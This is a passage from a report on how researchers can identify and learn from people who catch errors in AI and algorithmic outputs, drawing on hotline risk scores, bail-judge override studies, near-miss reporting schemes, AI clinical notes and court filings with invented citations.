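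On a new set of errors, the lucky reviewers would score about 40% on average. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to be followed by more ordinary ones. It affects low scorers too. Some of the airport screeners who have to take extra training would have scored better next time without it, so an airport that looked only at their later scores would overrate the training.

Statisticians correct for luck by moving each score towards the group's average, a method called shrinkage. The less reliable the score, the further it moves:

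estimated catch rate = average + reliability × (score − average)

In the example with 200 identical reviewers, reliability is zero and the best estimate of everyone's catch rate is 40%. Suppose instead that true catch rates vary around the same average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If each reviewer is tested on 20 errors, reliability is about 0.47, so the best estimate for someone who scored 70% is 54%. With 100 errors each, reliability is about 0.81 and the estimate for the same score is 64%.

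A more direct check is to test reviewers twice. Researchers can use the first set of cases to choose promising reviewers and a fresh set to measure how good they are. They should leave the first scores out of that measurement, because they chose these reviewers for scoring high. If a second test isn't possible, researchers can split existing records at random and see whether the people who do well on one half also do well on the other, as Buser and colleagues did to calculate reliability.

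### Hard cases and extreme scores

Someone who happens to be given easy errors to catch will also look skilled. In the used-car experiment, the odds of a right decision were about 60% lower for an advert one standard deviation harder than average. In the airport's covert tests, screeners' odds of finding the item were 88% lower in the most complex tests than in the simplest.

Giving everyone the same cases makes their catch rates comparable, but this is seldom possible in everyday work. Researchers can instead compare each person with colleagues who saw the same errors. Suppose one reviewer catches 12 of 20 errors when colleagues typically catch 14 of them, and another catches 8 of a different 20 when colleagues typically catch 5. The second reviewer has a lower catch rate but has done better. If no two people see the same errors, researchers can use a statistical model to estimate how hard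 each type of error is to catch, though this is less precise.

Rankings also mislead when some people have seen far fewer errors than others. If everyone's true catch rate is 40%, nearly 9% of reviewers who see five errors will catch at least four of them, while fewer than 1% of those who see 20 will catch at least 70%. The top of the ranking will therefore be mostly people who have seen few errors, unless researchers first shrink the scores toward the group average.

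In 2012 Denrell and Liu went further and showed that the most successful people can be less able, on average, than those just below them. In *A normative theory of luck*, Liu and Tsay (2023) explain this with a model in which results depend on ability and on how strongly early success leads to more success. If people differ much more in how strongly their success builds on itself than in ability, the most extreme results go mainly to people who were lucky early and whose luck led to more success. Liu and Tsay cite an analysis of 8,297 acts in the US singles chart from 1980 to 2008. Acts that reached the top 20 could expect their next single to reach only about 40th to 45th place, and acts that had peaked between 22nd and 30th had the best prospects.

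A reputation for catching AI errors could raise a person's count of everyday catches. Colleagues may send their suspicious drafts to a pharmacist who is known for spotting AI errors, and that pharmacist will then record more catches than others who are just as able. Voluntary reports distort the count further, since some people report far more of their catches than others. Reputation shouldn't affect scores on a test with planted errors, because catching one error doesn't help a reviewer catch the next. If everyone sees the same number of errors of similar difficulty, a higher score is a sign of greater ability.

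Denrell, Liu and Le Mens show in *When More Selection is Worse* that when performance depends on both skill and chance, repeatedly selecting the top performers can first raise the average skill of those who remain and then lower it. Researchers who want to learn from people who catch errors well would do better to study a group who scored well on two separate sets of cases than to keep narrowing the field to one top scorer.

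## Two field studies of people who overrode algorithms well

Two American studies come closest to a positive deviance study of AI oversight. In one, a software fault gave workers at a child abuse hotline wrong risk scores, but they often made the decisions that the correct scores would have supported. In the other, a small minority of bail judges did better by overriding an algorithm than they would have by following it. Both studies concern risk scores, which are predictions calculated from official records, rather than text written by language models. A score contains no statements to check, so anyone who doubts it needs a reason from another source.

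### Wrong scores at a child abuse hotline

Hotlines in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, take 15,000 calls a year about possible abuse or neglect, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). The county must investigate some reports, such as those of sexual abuse, but call workers decide which of the others to pursue. They have the caller's account and a database with hundreds of facts about the family's dealings with public services.

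Since 2016 they have also had a risk score. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) describes it as an estimate of how likely a judge is to order the child's removal from home within two years. The early version also estimated how likely someone was to report the child again, turned both estimates into scores from 1 to 20, and showed workers the highest score for any child in the case. If a child scored 18 or more for removal, the tool labelled the investigation mandatory, though workers could close the case with a supervisor's approval.

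For a time, some of the tool's database queries wrongly returned zeros, so a family with a long history could look as if it had none. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this fault to study what people do with wrong scores, since deliberately misleading staff about real children would be unethical. They recalculated the score each case should have had and compared it with the score the worker saw. The two were usually the same or close, but sometimes differed a great deal.

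The researchers left out cases without a score, cases the law required the county to investigate, and families already under investigation. This left 11,802 referrals, the county's term for cases opened by a call.

| Referrals | Share that workers sent for investigation |
|---|---|
| Shown score of 11–15, too low | Almost 60% |
| Shown score of 11–15, correct or too high | About 30% |
| Labelled mandatory by mistake | 57% |
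| All those labelled mandatory | 66% |
| All those that should have had the label, with or without it | 71% |

Workers were best at spotting scores that were too low. They investigated cases that deserved the mandatory label about equally often whatever score they saw, even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low. They were worse at spotting scores that were too high, and did so clearly only among the highest scores.

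This difference may reflect what people in the job fear most, since closing the case of a child in danger is worse than making an unnecessary visit. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations containing human errors. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh but follow ones that were too lenient for violent offences. People may catch errors in one direction much more often than in the other, as the Greek teachers did with wrong grades.

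Workers were only modestly good at telling mistaken mandatory labels from correct ones. They closed 43% of the mistakenly labelled cases. If they closed about 29% of the correctly labelled ones, the same share as for all cases that deserved the label, their discrimination (d′) was only about 0.4, little better than that of the used-car buyers. But closing a correctly labelled case wasn't always a mistake, because the county can't investigate everything and expects workers to consider more than the score, such as whether someone has recently looked into the same family.

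### Whether the workers noticed the errors

De-Arteaga and colleagues judge the workers against the corrected score, but that score can also be wrong, so a worker who disagreed with it may have been right. *Better Together?* (2025) cites an internal county report from 2019 in which the tool had an AUC of 0.72. If one of two children is later removed from home and the other is not, the tool gives the removed child the higher score about 72% of the time.

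Some evidence of how serious the cases were does not depend on the score. After an investigation, a social worker decides whether to offer the family services. Among investigated cases with shown scores of 11 to 15, the family received services in more than half of those whose scores were too low, but in only 15% of the others. So the cases with scores that were too low were more serious. No such evidence exists for the cases that workers closed, so nobody can tell how many serious ones they missed.

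It is also unclear whether the workers noticed that scores were wrong. Someone who never looked at the score, but listened to the call and read the records, would also have investigated more of the serious cases. The workers didn't ignore the tool altogether. Before it arrived, they investigated 58% of the cases that would have deserved the mandatory label. Afterwards they investigated 71%, while the share of all cases they investigated stayed at about 45%. But they may have paid attention to some scores and not others.

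A later study, *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026), suggests that this happens. It analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they disregarded scores in the middle of the range and paid attention to extreme ones. If the Allegheny workers did the same, their most impressive result, for scores of 11 to 15, may come from cases in which they largely ignored the score. The children were just as well protected whether the workers spotted wrong scores or ignored them. But if the workers never spotted the errors, a researcher might learn nothing by asking how they did it.

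### Why the hotline workers did well

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several explanations, based partly on conversations with county staff. The most important is that workers could still hear the caller's account and open the original records. When the tool wrongly counted a family's past cases as zero, the right number was still in the database. Workers had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so they knew how to read the records without it. And they were free to disagree with the tool, though closing a case labelled mandatory required a supervisor's approval.

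The tool didn't explain its scores, which may also have helped. If the screen had listed the facts behind each score, workers might have trusted the list and stopped opening the records, though they might just as easily have seen the zeros and discovered the fault.

The researchers tested none of these explanations. All the workers had access to the records, and the study didn't compare those who had worked without the tool with those who had always used it. It also reports results for the workers as a group, so it can't show whether a few of them made most of the good decisions.

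In *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cheng and Chouldechova compared hotline workers by experience. Senior workers were far more likely to send a case for investigation, even after the researchers allowed for the risk score. This could mean that experienced workers recognise dangers the tool misses, or just that they are more cautious.

Later research on the Allegheny workers helps explain why they disagreed with the tool. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) found that workers' decisions reduced the racial disparities in the tool's recommendations. In GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a summary of that study, a worker says that a prison term from ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". The tool may have recorded the prison term accurately, but the worker thinks it no longer matters.

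According to the summary, workers reduced the disparities whether or not they meant to. De-Arteaga and colleagues had found little change in racial disparities after the tool arrived. The two findings are consistent if the workers were offsetting disparities that the tool alone would have caused.

Some workers also disliked the tool. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues found in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* that workers could see it as an obstacle and treat it as an adversary. Workers with that attitude would override many scores, but not necessarily the ones that were wrong.

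*Better Together?*, a randomised trial of a similar tool in another county, shows that people can benefit from a score without relying on it alone. The researchers had trained staff not to decide by the score alone. Teams heard the whole account of the call before anyone looked up the score, then talked until everyone agreed. Access to the score reduced later hospitalisations of children, even though the teams investigated the same share of families. The trial varied who saw the score, not who could see the records, so it does not show whether people need the records to correct a bad score.

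### Comparing judges with an algorithm

The study of bail judges shows more about individuals because it measures how well each judge did. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) analysed 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges decided whether to release each defendant before trial. By law, they could consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning that the defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again.

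An algorithm gave each defendant points for factors such as age and past arrests, and recommended detention for the roughly 16% with the highest risk of a new arrest. Judges could disagree, and they released 54% of the people the algorithm would have detained and detained 12% of those it would have released.

Judges can't be ranked simply by how many of the people they release go on to commit misconduct. A strict judge who releases only the safest defendants will tend to have a lower misconduct rate than a lenient judge who is just as good at judging risk. So Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge releases 80% of defendants, they work out what would have happened if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest scores. Then they subtract:

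effect of the judge's discretion = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

A judge who wants to release more people than the algorithm recommends, but agrees with it about who is riskiest, scores zero. A negative score means the judge is better than the algorithm at telling who is risky.

The algorithm would have released some people whom the judge detained, and no one knows how they would have behaved. The researchers estimate this by comparing judges. Judges work in shifts, so which judge a defendant gets is close to random among people arrested at the same time and place, and each judge sees a similar mix of people. If one judge released everyone whose score was below a certain cut-off, the misconduct rate among those people would be a good estimate for all defendants below the cut-off, including those whom other judges detained.

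At low cut-offs, at least one judge generally released everyone. At higher cut-offs, the researchers have to extrapolate. Suppose that among defendants below a cut-off, judges who release 80% see a misconduct rate of 12% and those who release 90% see a rate of 13%. Extending the line to a 100% release rate gives a misconduct rate of 14%.

Angelova and colleagues repeated this for cut-offs across the range of judges' release rates and joined the results into a curve. For example, when the algorithm releases 84.5% of defendants, its estimated misconduct rate is 13.8%. A judge who released the same share and had a misconduct rate of 16.2% would be 2.4 percentage points worse than the algorithm.

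### Most judges did worse than the algorithm

The judges' overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 points compared with the algorithm at the same release rates. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and about 10% did better, and Angelova and colleagues report the same percentages in the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025. For most of these judges, the result supports following the algorithm.

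The finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm persists under different methods and definitions. Under several other ways of extrapolating in the 2023 paper, 87% to 98% of judges underperform the algorithm. The share is still 76% if misconduct means only missing court, and 94% if it means only arrest for a violent crime.

The researchers also make a more startling but less reliable claim, that 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing people at random. The figure falls to 41% if the researchers don't adjust for when each case came up, and rises to 92% if they fit a curve instead of a straight line. The claim also implies, oddly, that the judges detained unusually safe people. The misconduct rate was 15.9% among the people they released, and the researchers estimate that it would have been 14.7% if the judges had released everyone. Since the judges released 83%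 of defendants, the rate among those they detained would have been only about 9%. But the 14.7% estimate is uncertain enough that the true rate among detained defendants could be more than twice as high.

The finding that 10% of the judges beat the algorithm is also less certain than it looks. Ten per cent of 62 judges is about six people, and the margin of error runs from almost none to about 14. The number falls to one or two in the versions of the analysis that use a curve or leave out the adjustment for timing. About 5% of the judges beat a more sophisticated algorithm that uses the same facts.

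The evidence is stronger that some judges are consistently better than others, whether or not they beat the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, leaving 54 judges with at least 100 cases in each. A judge who did one point worse than another in the first half typically did 0.69 points worse in the second. After correction for chance, the correlation between the halves was 0.64. But the scores are too noisy to identify the best individual judges with confidence. The experiments with wrong AI advice had no comparable retest.

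### What set the better judges apart

To find out what the better judges did, the researchers had to use a looser standard. They put every judge with more than a one in ten chance of beating the algorithm in a stronger group and everyone else in a weaker group. The stronger group handled about a fifth of the cases. Some of its judges probably did worse than the algorithm, so findings about the group may not apply to the top 10%.

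Most of the obvious explanations did not account for the difference between the two groups. Both overrode the algorithm about equally often, for people with similar scores and criminal records. Years of experience, a law degree and having been a prosecutor made no significant difference, nor did the judge's sex, race or political party. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group. This was the only significant difference in background, and it was no longer significant when the researchers considered all the characteristics together. A court would therefore have had almost no basis for picking its best judges from their CVs.

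Angelova and colleagues conclude that the difference comes from how judges use private information. This is anything the algorithm does not consider, relevant or not, including a defendant's race and signs of mental illness. Much of it is in a report that every judge receives. Judges in this city usually decide from that report before the hearing, which lasts less than five minutes, so the researchers could see most of what the judges knew.

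The table shows how four of these details changed the chance of release, in percentage points, for defendants who were otherwise alike on paper.

| Detail in the report | Stronger judges | Weaker judges |
|---|---|---|
| No telephone number | −6.4 | −9.6 |
| Address in another state | −3.3 | −9.1 |
| Charge involving violence against an adult | −4.4 | −2.0 |
| Aggravating factor noted by a pretrial officer | −0.5 | +2.3 |

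According to the researchers, the first two details are weak predictors of misconduct and the last two are better ones, so the weaker judges reacted more to the less predictive details. The difference for telephone numbers could be due to chance, but the other three differences are statistically significant.

The groups also set different release conditions. The weaker judges were about 10 percentage points more likely to require money, while the stronger ones were 9 points more likely to order drug or alcohol treatment and 13 points more likely to order supervision.

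Weaker and stronger judges also reacted differently after hearing the case of a person arrested for a serious violent crime while on release before trial. The judge had usually not been the one who released that person, and the case gave almost no information about the next defendant. Yet weaker judges' release rates fell by 5.6 points over the next four shifts, while stronger judges' rates barely moved. The drop had disappeared by the fourth shift. The difference between the groups falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

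28 of the judges answered a survey about what they consider when deciding whether to require money for release. The stronger and weaker judges said they gave similar weight to facts that the algorithm also uses. The stronger judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and the defendant's finances, and the weaker ones said they gave more weight to race and sex. Both differences are only borderline significant, and people don't always know or admit what influences them. But the answers about race fit the court records, which show that the stronger judges tended to have smaller disparities between white and non-white defendants who posed the same risk.

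### How much private information explains

These findings point in the same direction, but they explain little of the gap between the groups. The stronger judges' misconduct rates were 1.5 points below the algorithm's and the weaker judges' were 3.5 points above it, a gap of five points. Angelova and colleagues built a model that predicted each group's decisions from the facts the algorithm uses, then added details from the reports. This raised the weaker judges' predicted misconduct rate by 0.3 points and lowered the stronger judges' by 0.1.

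The researchers attribute much of the rest to private information because the stronger judges did better than the model of their own decisions and the weaker judges did worse. But they had already sorted the judges by their results, and a lucky judge would also do better than a model that predicts only whom the judge releases. The retest suggests that luck can't account for the whole difference, but it doesn't show what the skill consists of.

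Angelova and colleagues measure a judge by what released defendants go on to do, and treat this as a test of prediction. But if conditions of release such as treatment or supervision prevent some misconduct, the stronger judges may be better at reducing risk rather than at predicting it. That skill would also be worth learning from, but it is different from catching an algorithm's errors.

Pressure to do well did not have the same effect as skill. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election followed the advice to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote. Misconduct rates hardly changed, and the judges soon went back to their old habits.

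### What the hotline and the courts have in common

In both studies, the people who overrode well seem to have relied on facts the algorithm missed or did not use. The radiologists with extra background information are a similar case. But the bail study shows that access to such facts is not enough. All 62 judges received the same kind of report, and most would have done better to ignore everything in it except the algorithm's recommendation. An employer who gives reviewers more information than the AI has may get better overrides from a few and worse ones from the rest.

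The kind of error probably matters as well. The hotline tool had some facts wrong, and workers could find the right ones in the database. As far as anyone knows, the bail algorithm had its facts right but sometimes failed to predict what a person would do, which no record could have settled on the day of the decision. This may be why the hotline workers look better than the judges, although the studies measure success too differently to compare their results directly. A language model that leaves an illness out of a patient's history makes an error like the hotline tool's, while recommending the wrong candidate for a job may be more like the bail algorithm's errors.

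The studies also don't settle whether experience helps. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the hotline workers had done the job without a score. Experience didn't distinguish the better judges from the rest, but the city had been giving its judges risk scores since the mid-2000s, so many of the experienced judges may have used them for years. Neither study compares people who learned the job with an algorithm to people who learned it without one.

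Neither study can show what caused the good overrides, because neither changed how people worked. To test the explanations for the hotline workers' overrides, researchers could give workers copies of old cases, some with wrong scores, and let only half of the workers open the records. For the courts, Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges which facts to consider and telling them which of the people they released went on to commit misconduct, but they did not try either idea.

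The bail study got further than the hotline study in finding positive deviants, because it measured individuals and checked that the differences between them lasted. But unlike the heart-attack researchers, the bail researchers did not then visit the best performers and ask how they worked. The judges rated 19 factors that the researchers had chosen, so the study could not have revealed a habit missing from that list, such as reading the report before looking at the recommendation.

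## Recording catches and reconstructing how they were made

The bail study identified judges who overrode an algorithm well, but couldn't show how they had reached any particular decision. To learn how people catch AI errors, researchers need a record of each catch and an account of it from the person who made it. Hospital reporting systems, software logs and court files all contain catches, but each over-represents some kinds and leaves out others.

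### Voluntary reports

In August 2026 the American patient-safety organisation ECRI opened its problem reporting network to errors by AI tools, including those that somebody caught before they reached a patient. The network has taken reports about medical devices since 1972. ECRI's specialists investigate every report and tell the sender what they found.

ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly managers in charge of quality, safety or compliance. In the past year, 31% had seen an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine per cent, or about 11 people, said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care.

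These figures probably reflect how little AI output managers read. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (2026), Taylor, Jost and colleagues report that physicians at UC Davis Health in California checked 356 AI-drafted notes and found a problem in about a third. Voluntary reports may also miss errors, since people who are unsure whether they saw one, as 35% were, are unlikely to report it.

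People who recognise an error often don't report it. *Perceived reporting-system function, reporting barriers, and formal near-miss reporting* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a survey of 2,200 operating room nurses at a Chinese hospital. In the previous year, 70.5% had seen at least one near miss, but only 30.8% of those nurses had formally reported any. The nurses gave their numbers in ranges, and if the true numbers were around the middle of each range, they reported about one near miss in five.

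Of all the nurses surveyed, 63% said fear of blame stopped them from reporting and 57% said lack of time did. Only 36% found reporting easy, and 23% said they received feedback afterwards. Nurses with a better opinion of the reporting system were much more likely to have used it, but they may have formed that opinion by using it.

Lee (2021) interviewed nine South Korean nurses for *Understanding nurses’ experiences with near‐miss error reporting omissions in large hospitals* and found that they often didn't think of a near miss as an error. Some didn't know whom to tell. Others hadn't heard of any action being taken after a report, and one nurse with ten years' experience felt they were "making a fuss out of nothing".

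Hewitt and Chreim describe a problem that resembles everyday work with AI. Nurses at the Ontario hospital kept finding dry alcohol swabs. They would open five or six packets to find a wet one and then carry on, until somebody asked why it kept happening. A doctor who deletes the same invented phrase from one AI draft after another is also fixing the problem for one patient at a time.

Reporting an AI's error should be less awkward than reporting a colleague's, because no colleague gets blamed. But it still takes time, and the reporter may never learn the outcome. Voluntary reports therefore probably overrepresent errors that alarmed someone who had time to report them.

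### Good catch schemes

Some hospitals have tried to increase reporting by praising it. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas began calling near misses "good catches", set up a competition between teams and introduced a safety report at the end of each shift. Becker's ASC, a trade publication, says that reports of potential errors rose by 1,468% in six months. According to Relias Media's *Enlist staff to find system flaws before errors occur*, a team earned one point for each good catch it reported, so it could win by reporting trivial errors. The increase therefore doesn't show that patients were any safer.

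As'ad (2026), in *Near Miss Reporting and Organizational Learning in Health Care*, points out that when near-miss reports increase, managers can't tell whether care has become more dangerous or staff more willing to report. With AI, an increase could also mean that the supplier has changed the model.

Feedback may work as well as competition. *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* describes a pilot on two nursing units in which staff received follow-up on their reports. Reports rose from four to ten a week, and the share about near misses rose from 6.25% to 47%, which is an increase from about one near-miss report a month to nearly five a week. Herzer, Mirrer and Xie (2016), in *Patient safety reporting systems*, note that many hospitals don't reliably tell staff what came of their reports.

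The changes a hospital makes in response to reports are a better measure of success than the number of reports it receives. At Johns Hopkins, a "Good Catch Award" programme led to 27 safety changes in two years, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Hospital workers rewarded for reporting errors before they happen*.

Radiologists in Leeds have gone further and discussed how their colleagues made each catch. *Does learning from mistakes have to be painful?* describes meetings at which they reviewed both mistakes in reading scans and "good spots", where someone had noticed a subtle finding that others might have missed. The organisers named that person and gave them a bottle of local beer or another small gift. Over five years, 49 of the cases discussed, about 8%, were good spots.

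The good spots often involved the same pitfalls as the mistakes, so the department could compare catches with misses. But good spots gradually replaced mistakes in the meetings, and a department that stopped discussing mistakes would no longer be able to make that comparison.

### Praise for good work in general

Learning from Excellence, a British scheme, invites staff to report anything a colleague has done well. The colleague receives the praise, and organisers interview some of the people involved to find out what others could learn.

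The children's intensive care unit in Birmingham where the scheme began used it to improve antibiotic prescribing. The project team sent 554 reports over six months praising good prescribing or prompt treatment, and held 76 short interviews (Jones, Isaac and colleagues, 2019, *Impact of Positive Feedback on Antimicrobial Stewardship*). The share of prescriptions that met the unit's "gold standard" rose from 46% to 73%. Use of antimicrobial drugs was 6.5% lower than in the same months of the previous year, with no measurable rise in infections caught in hospital.

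The project had no control group, so other changes may explain some of the improvement. Staff also began to review prescriptions more often, although nobody had praised them for it, perhaps because they knew the team was watching. They got no better at recording when they had decided to treat an infection, despite the team's efforts. Jones and colleagues suggest that the praise was spread across too many people, since about 300 shared that task while only about 30 wrote prescriptions.

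A controlled study in Norway, *No effect of learning from excellence on patient safety culture* (Birkeli, Thomas and colleagues, 2026), compared staff surveys from a recovery unit that used the scheme with those from an intensive care unit that did not. After 16 months, the scheme had made no significant difference to work engagement, teamwork, working conditions or safety climate. The units were poorly matched and scores were already high, so the study could have missed a small benefit. It did not measure what happened to patients.

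Nurses in the recovery unit also said that people who never received praise could feel jealous or left out. This was partly why the unit stopped reading success stories aloud before every shift.

The two projects' results may differ because the Birmingham team praised and measured a few specific actions, while the Norwegian nurses could praise anything. If so, a scheme for AI errors should praise a particular check, such as comparing a draft with the drug list, rather than vigilance in general.

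### Logbooks and edited drafts

Researchers can avoid relying on volunteers' reports by asking a whole group to keep a log. *Registered nurses are key to detecting, correcting, and preventing medical errors* summarises a study by Ann Rogers and colleagues in which 502 critical care nurses kept logbooks for 28 days. In total, 184 of the nurses recorded 367 errors they had identified. The other 318 may have come across no errors, missed them, or not written them down.

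Observers can fill some of these gaps. *Recovery from medical errors* (Rothschild, Hurley and Landrigan, 2006) drew on both incident reports and direct observation of nurses in a coronary care unit, and found that the nurses often corrected errors. But a person can catch an error in an AI draft without doing anything an observer would notice.

Software can record every change to a draft with no effort from the reviewer. At UC Davis, the supplier of the AI scribe counted the words that physicians added, removed or replaced. Physicians left 14.9% of notes untouched. They changed 9% of the words in a typical note, but the averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

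The amount of editing is a poor guide to whether the AI made errors. The ear, nose and throat specialists found nothing wrong with any of the 26 drafts they rated, yet they changed about 34% of the words in a typical note. Family doctors, who did find errors, changed 8%. Only three of these specialists took part, and the supplier had editing figures for just 21 of their notes, but the difference fits what clinicians at the other Californian health system said about editing notes to meet billing rules and make them shorter. A serious error, such as a false statement that the patient has diabetes, may take only a few words to fix.

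An unedited draft is just as hard to interpret, since it may have been correct or the physician may not have read it. Taylor and colleagues suggest tracking the share of unedited notes to detect when physicians become less vigilant. But that share would also rise if the AI improved, so a hospital would need to check some of the unedited notes for errors before concluding that vigilance had dropped.

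An edit can even leave the error in place. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawsuit in which the defendants complained of invented quotations and legal claims in a brief that the other side had revised with AI. The lawyer responsible filed a corrected version the next day that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. A researcher who had only the edit log might have counted this as a catch.

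### Review forms

A short form can record the type of error and its potential harm, which an edit log can't. On the UC Davis form, physicians reported whether a draft included something by mistake, left something out, contained made-up information or was biased, and rated the potential harm of each error from 0 to 5. The form took a median of 38 seconds to fill in.

Physicians reported omissions in 18% of the 356 notes, fabrications in 11.5%, mistaken inclusions in 9.3% and bias in 1.1%. In 5.3% of the notes, they rated at least one error 4 or 5 for harm. If those notes were typical, the AI wrote about 400 drafts with errors that serious during the two-month pilot.

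The hospital asked each physician to rate 20 notes using a form that took only 38 seconds, but most rated fewer, despite reminders. These physicians had volunteered for the pilot, so others might rate even fewer.

The form could record only the errors that physicians noticed, and nobody compared the drafts with full transcripts to find the rest. The form also had no question about how physicians noticed the errors. Asking what first seemed wrong would take a little longer but would give researchers a starting point for an interview.

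### Errors that reach a court

On 18 April 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a New York bankruptcy judge for AI "hallucinations" in an emergency motion (Bloomberg Law, *Top Law Firm Apologizes to Bankruptcy Judge for AI Hallucination*, 2026). The motion cited cases that did not exist. Bar and Bench's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises to US court for filing errors* adds that the firm's standard review missed the errors.

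Lawyers from an opposing firm found the AI errors in Sullivan & Cromwell's motion, according to a New York Times story carried in The Star, *AI ‘hallucinations’ created errors in court filing, top law firm says* (2026). Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026) reports that the firm then checked its other filings in the case and found no more errors that it believed came from AI. This was a miss for Sullivan & Cromwell and a late catch by the opposing lawyers, because the motion had already reached the court.

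Opposing lawyers have good reason to look for errors, because a false citation damages the other side's case. They can also be paid for finding one. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered false AI citations.

Courts find such errors too. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware federal court found citations invented by AI and imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of the three lawyers involved. The third had said that the brief arrived at the last minute, but took responsibility for its errors.

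Court records over-represent errors that an opponent wants to find and anyone can prove, such as a case that doesn't exist. Few hospital notes or business reports get such hostile readers. Court records also omit errors that a law firm catches before filing, so they don't show how the firm's best reviewers work. But the records provide well-documented misses to compare with catches from inside a firm.

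### Asking how someone noticed

Records can show what a person corrected, but researchers usually have to ask how the person noticed it. They can use the critical decision method, which the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues developed in the 1980s while studying how experienced fire commanders make decisions. The interviewer goes over one real incident several times, asking for more detail each time. The table lists suggested questions for an AI error.

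| Step | Questions about an AI error |
|---|---|
| The person tells the whole story without interruption | What were you working on, and what happened from the moment you saw the draft? |
| The interviewer repeats the story, and together they build a timeline | When did you first have a doubt? When were you sure the draft was wrong? |
| They return to the moments when the person's view changed | What first seemed wrong? What had you expected to see? What did you check? What nearly led you to accept it? |
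| The interviewer changes the facts | Would you have noticed without meeting the patient? What would a new colleague have done? |

The question about nearly accepting the draft helps show what made the error convincing. The last step tests whether other people could make the same catch. For example, a physician in Seoul might have said they knew there was no splint because they had already written up the case by hand. Other doctors could not write up each case by hand first without losing the time the AI saves.

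The interviews in Learning from Excellence are much shorter. In Norway they took about five minutes and covered what had been excellent and how to make it happen more often. Such questions can produce useful ideas, as the group sessions at Parkland did, but they don't take the person back through the moments before a catch.

*Attempting to protect self and patient* shows what longer interviews can reveal, although the researchers used ordinary open questions rather than Klein's method. They interviewed 20 intensive care nurses and managers in Tehran, and most interviews lasted 30 to 90 minutes. Nurses described assessing the situation, identifying the error, analysing it, deciding who should correct it and reducing its effects.

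One nurse saw on a monitor that a patient's oxygen level was falling, looked at the patient and saw them turning blue, and then found a wrong setting on the ventilator. The nurse had three separate things to look at, while someone reading an AI summary of a patient they have never met may have only the summary unless they open the original record.

The Tehran nurses also admitted finding some errors by chance. Researchers need to know this because they can learn little about skill from a lucky catch. Some nurses had corrected their own errors in secret or told only a colleague who would not report them, so these corrections would never have appeared in a reporting system.

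More experienced people may have more catches to describe. In *Enhancing Patient Safety*, 184 hospital nurses had corrected an average of 22 errors each, and those with more education and expertise had corrected more. They may have been better at it, or they may have cared for sicker patients and so encountered more errors.

Video can help people remember what they did. Aviation Week's *A New Approach To Resilient Performance In Aviation Safety*, an opinion piece by the president of Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, describes a project by the university and NASA. Pilots fly simulated routes with problems such as heavy traffic and shifting winds, then review the flight and explain what they were doing at each stage. Researchers use speech recognition and other software to search the recordings for signs that crews anticipated a problem or coordinated their response.

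The article says that pilots seldom reflect on the routine difficulties they overcome, so the review may bring out things they would not otherwise mention. The article gives no results from the project. Reviewers of AI drafts could similarly go back over a recording of their screen, which would show whether they opened the drug list before or after changing the dose.

### Hindsight and unreliable explanations

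People's explanations of their catches may be honest but wrong. One reason is hindsight bias, the tendency to believe, after learning an outcome, that it was obvious all along. A doctor who deleted a sentence on a hunch and later learns it was false may remember having been certain. If the sentence had been true, the doctor would probably have forgotten the hunch.

People also have limited insight into why they act as they do. In the 1970s the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to pick the pair on the far right, but none of them gave its position as a reason. Someone who catches an AI error because the layout looks odd might sincerely say they caught it because they always check the facts.

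Researchers can reduce these problems by interviewing people soon after the catch and comparing their answers with a screen recording. Better still, they could ask people what they thought of the draft before telling them whether they were right. But anyone who knows of an error in a live medical record has to correct it at once, so researchers could delay telling people only with practice cases or copies of old cases.

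The most useful safeguard is to pair each catch with a miss on a similar case, to see which habits distinguish the reviewer who caught the error from the one who missed it. The interviewer would ask both reviewers the same questions, ideally without knowing who had caught the error, and would also ask each about a correct draft.

Researchers may have to plant errors to get enough pairs. With practice cases they could also give both reviewers exactly the same draft.

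### An example of a record

The following record is an invented illustration. A useful record of a catch would separate what someone has verified from what the reviewer remembers.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| AI output | Draft clinic note: "Continue metformin at current dose" |
| Correct version | The doctor had halved the dose during the visit, as the audio recording confirms |
| First doubt | The plan did not mention the kidney test behind the change (from memory) |
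| Check | Opened the prescription list, which showed the new dose (confirmed by the screen log) |
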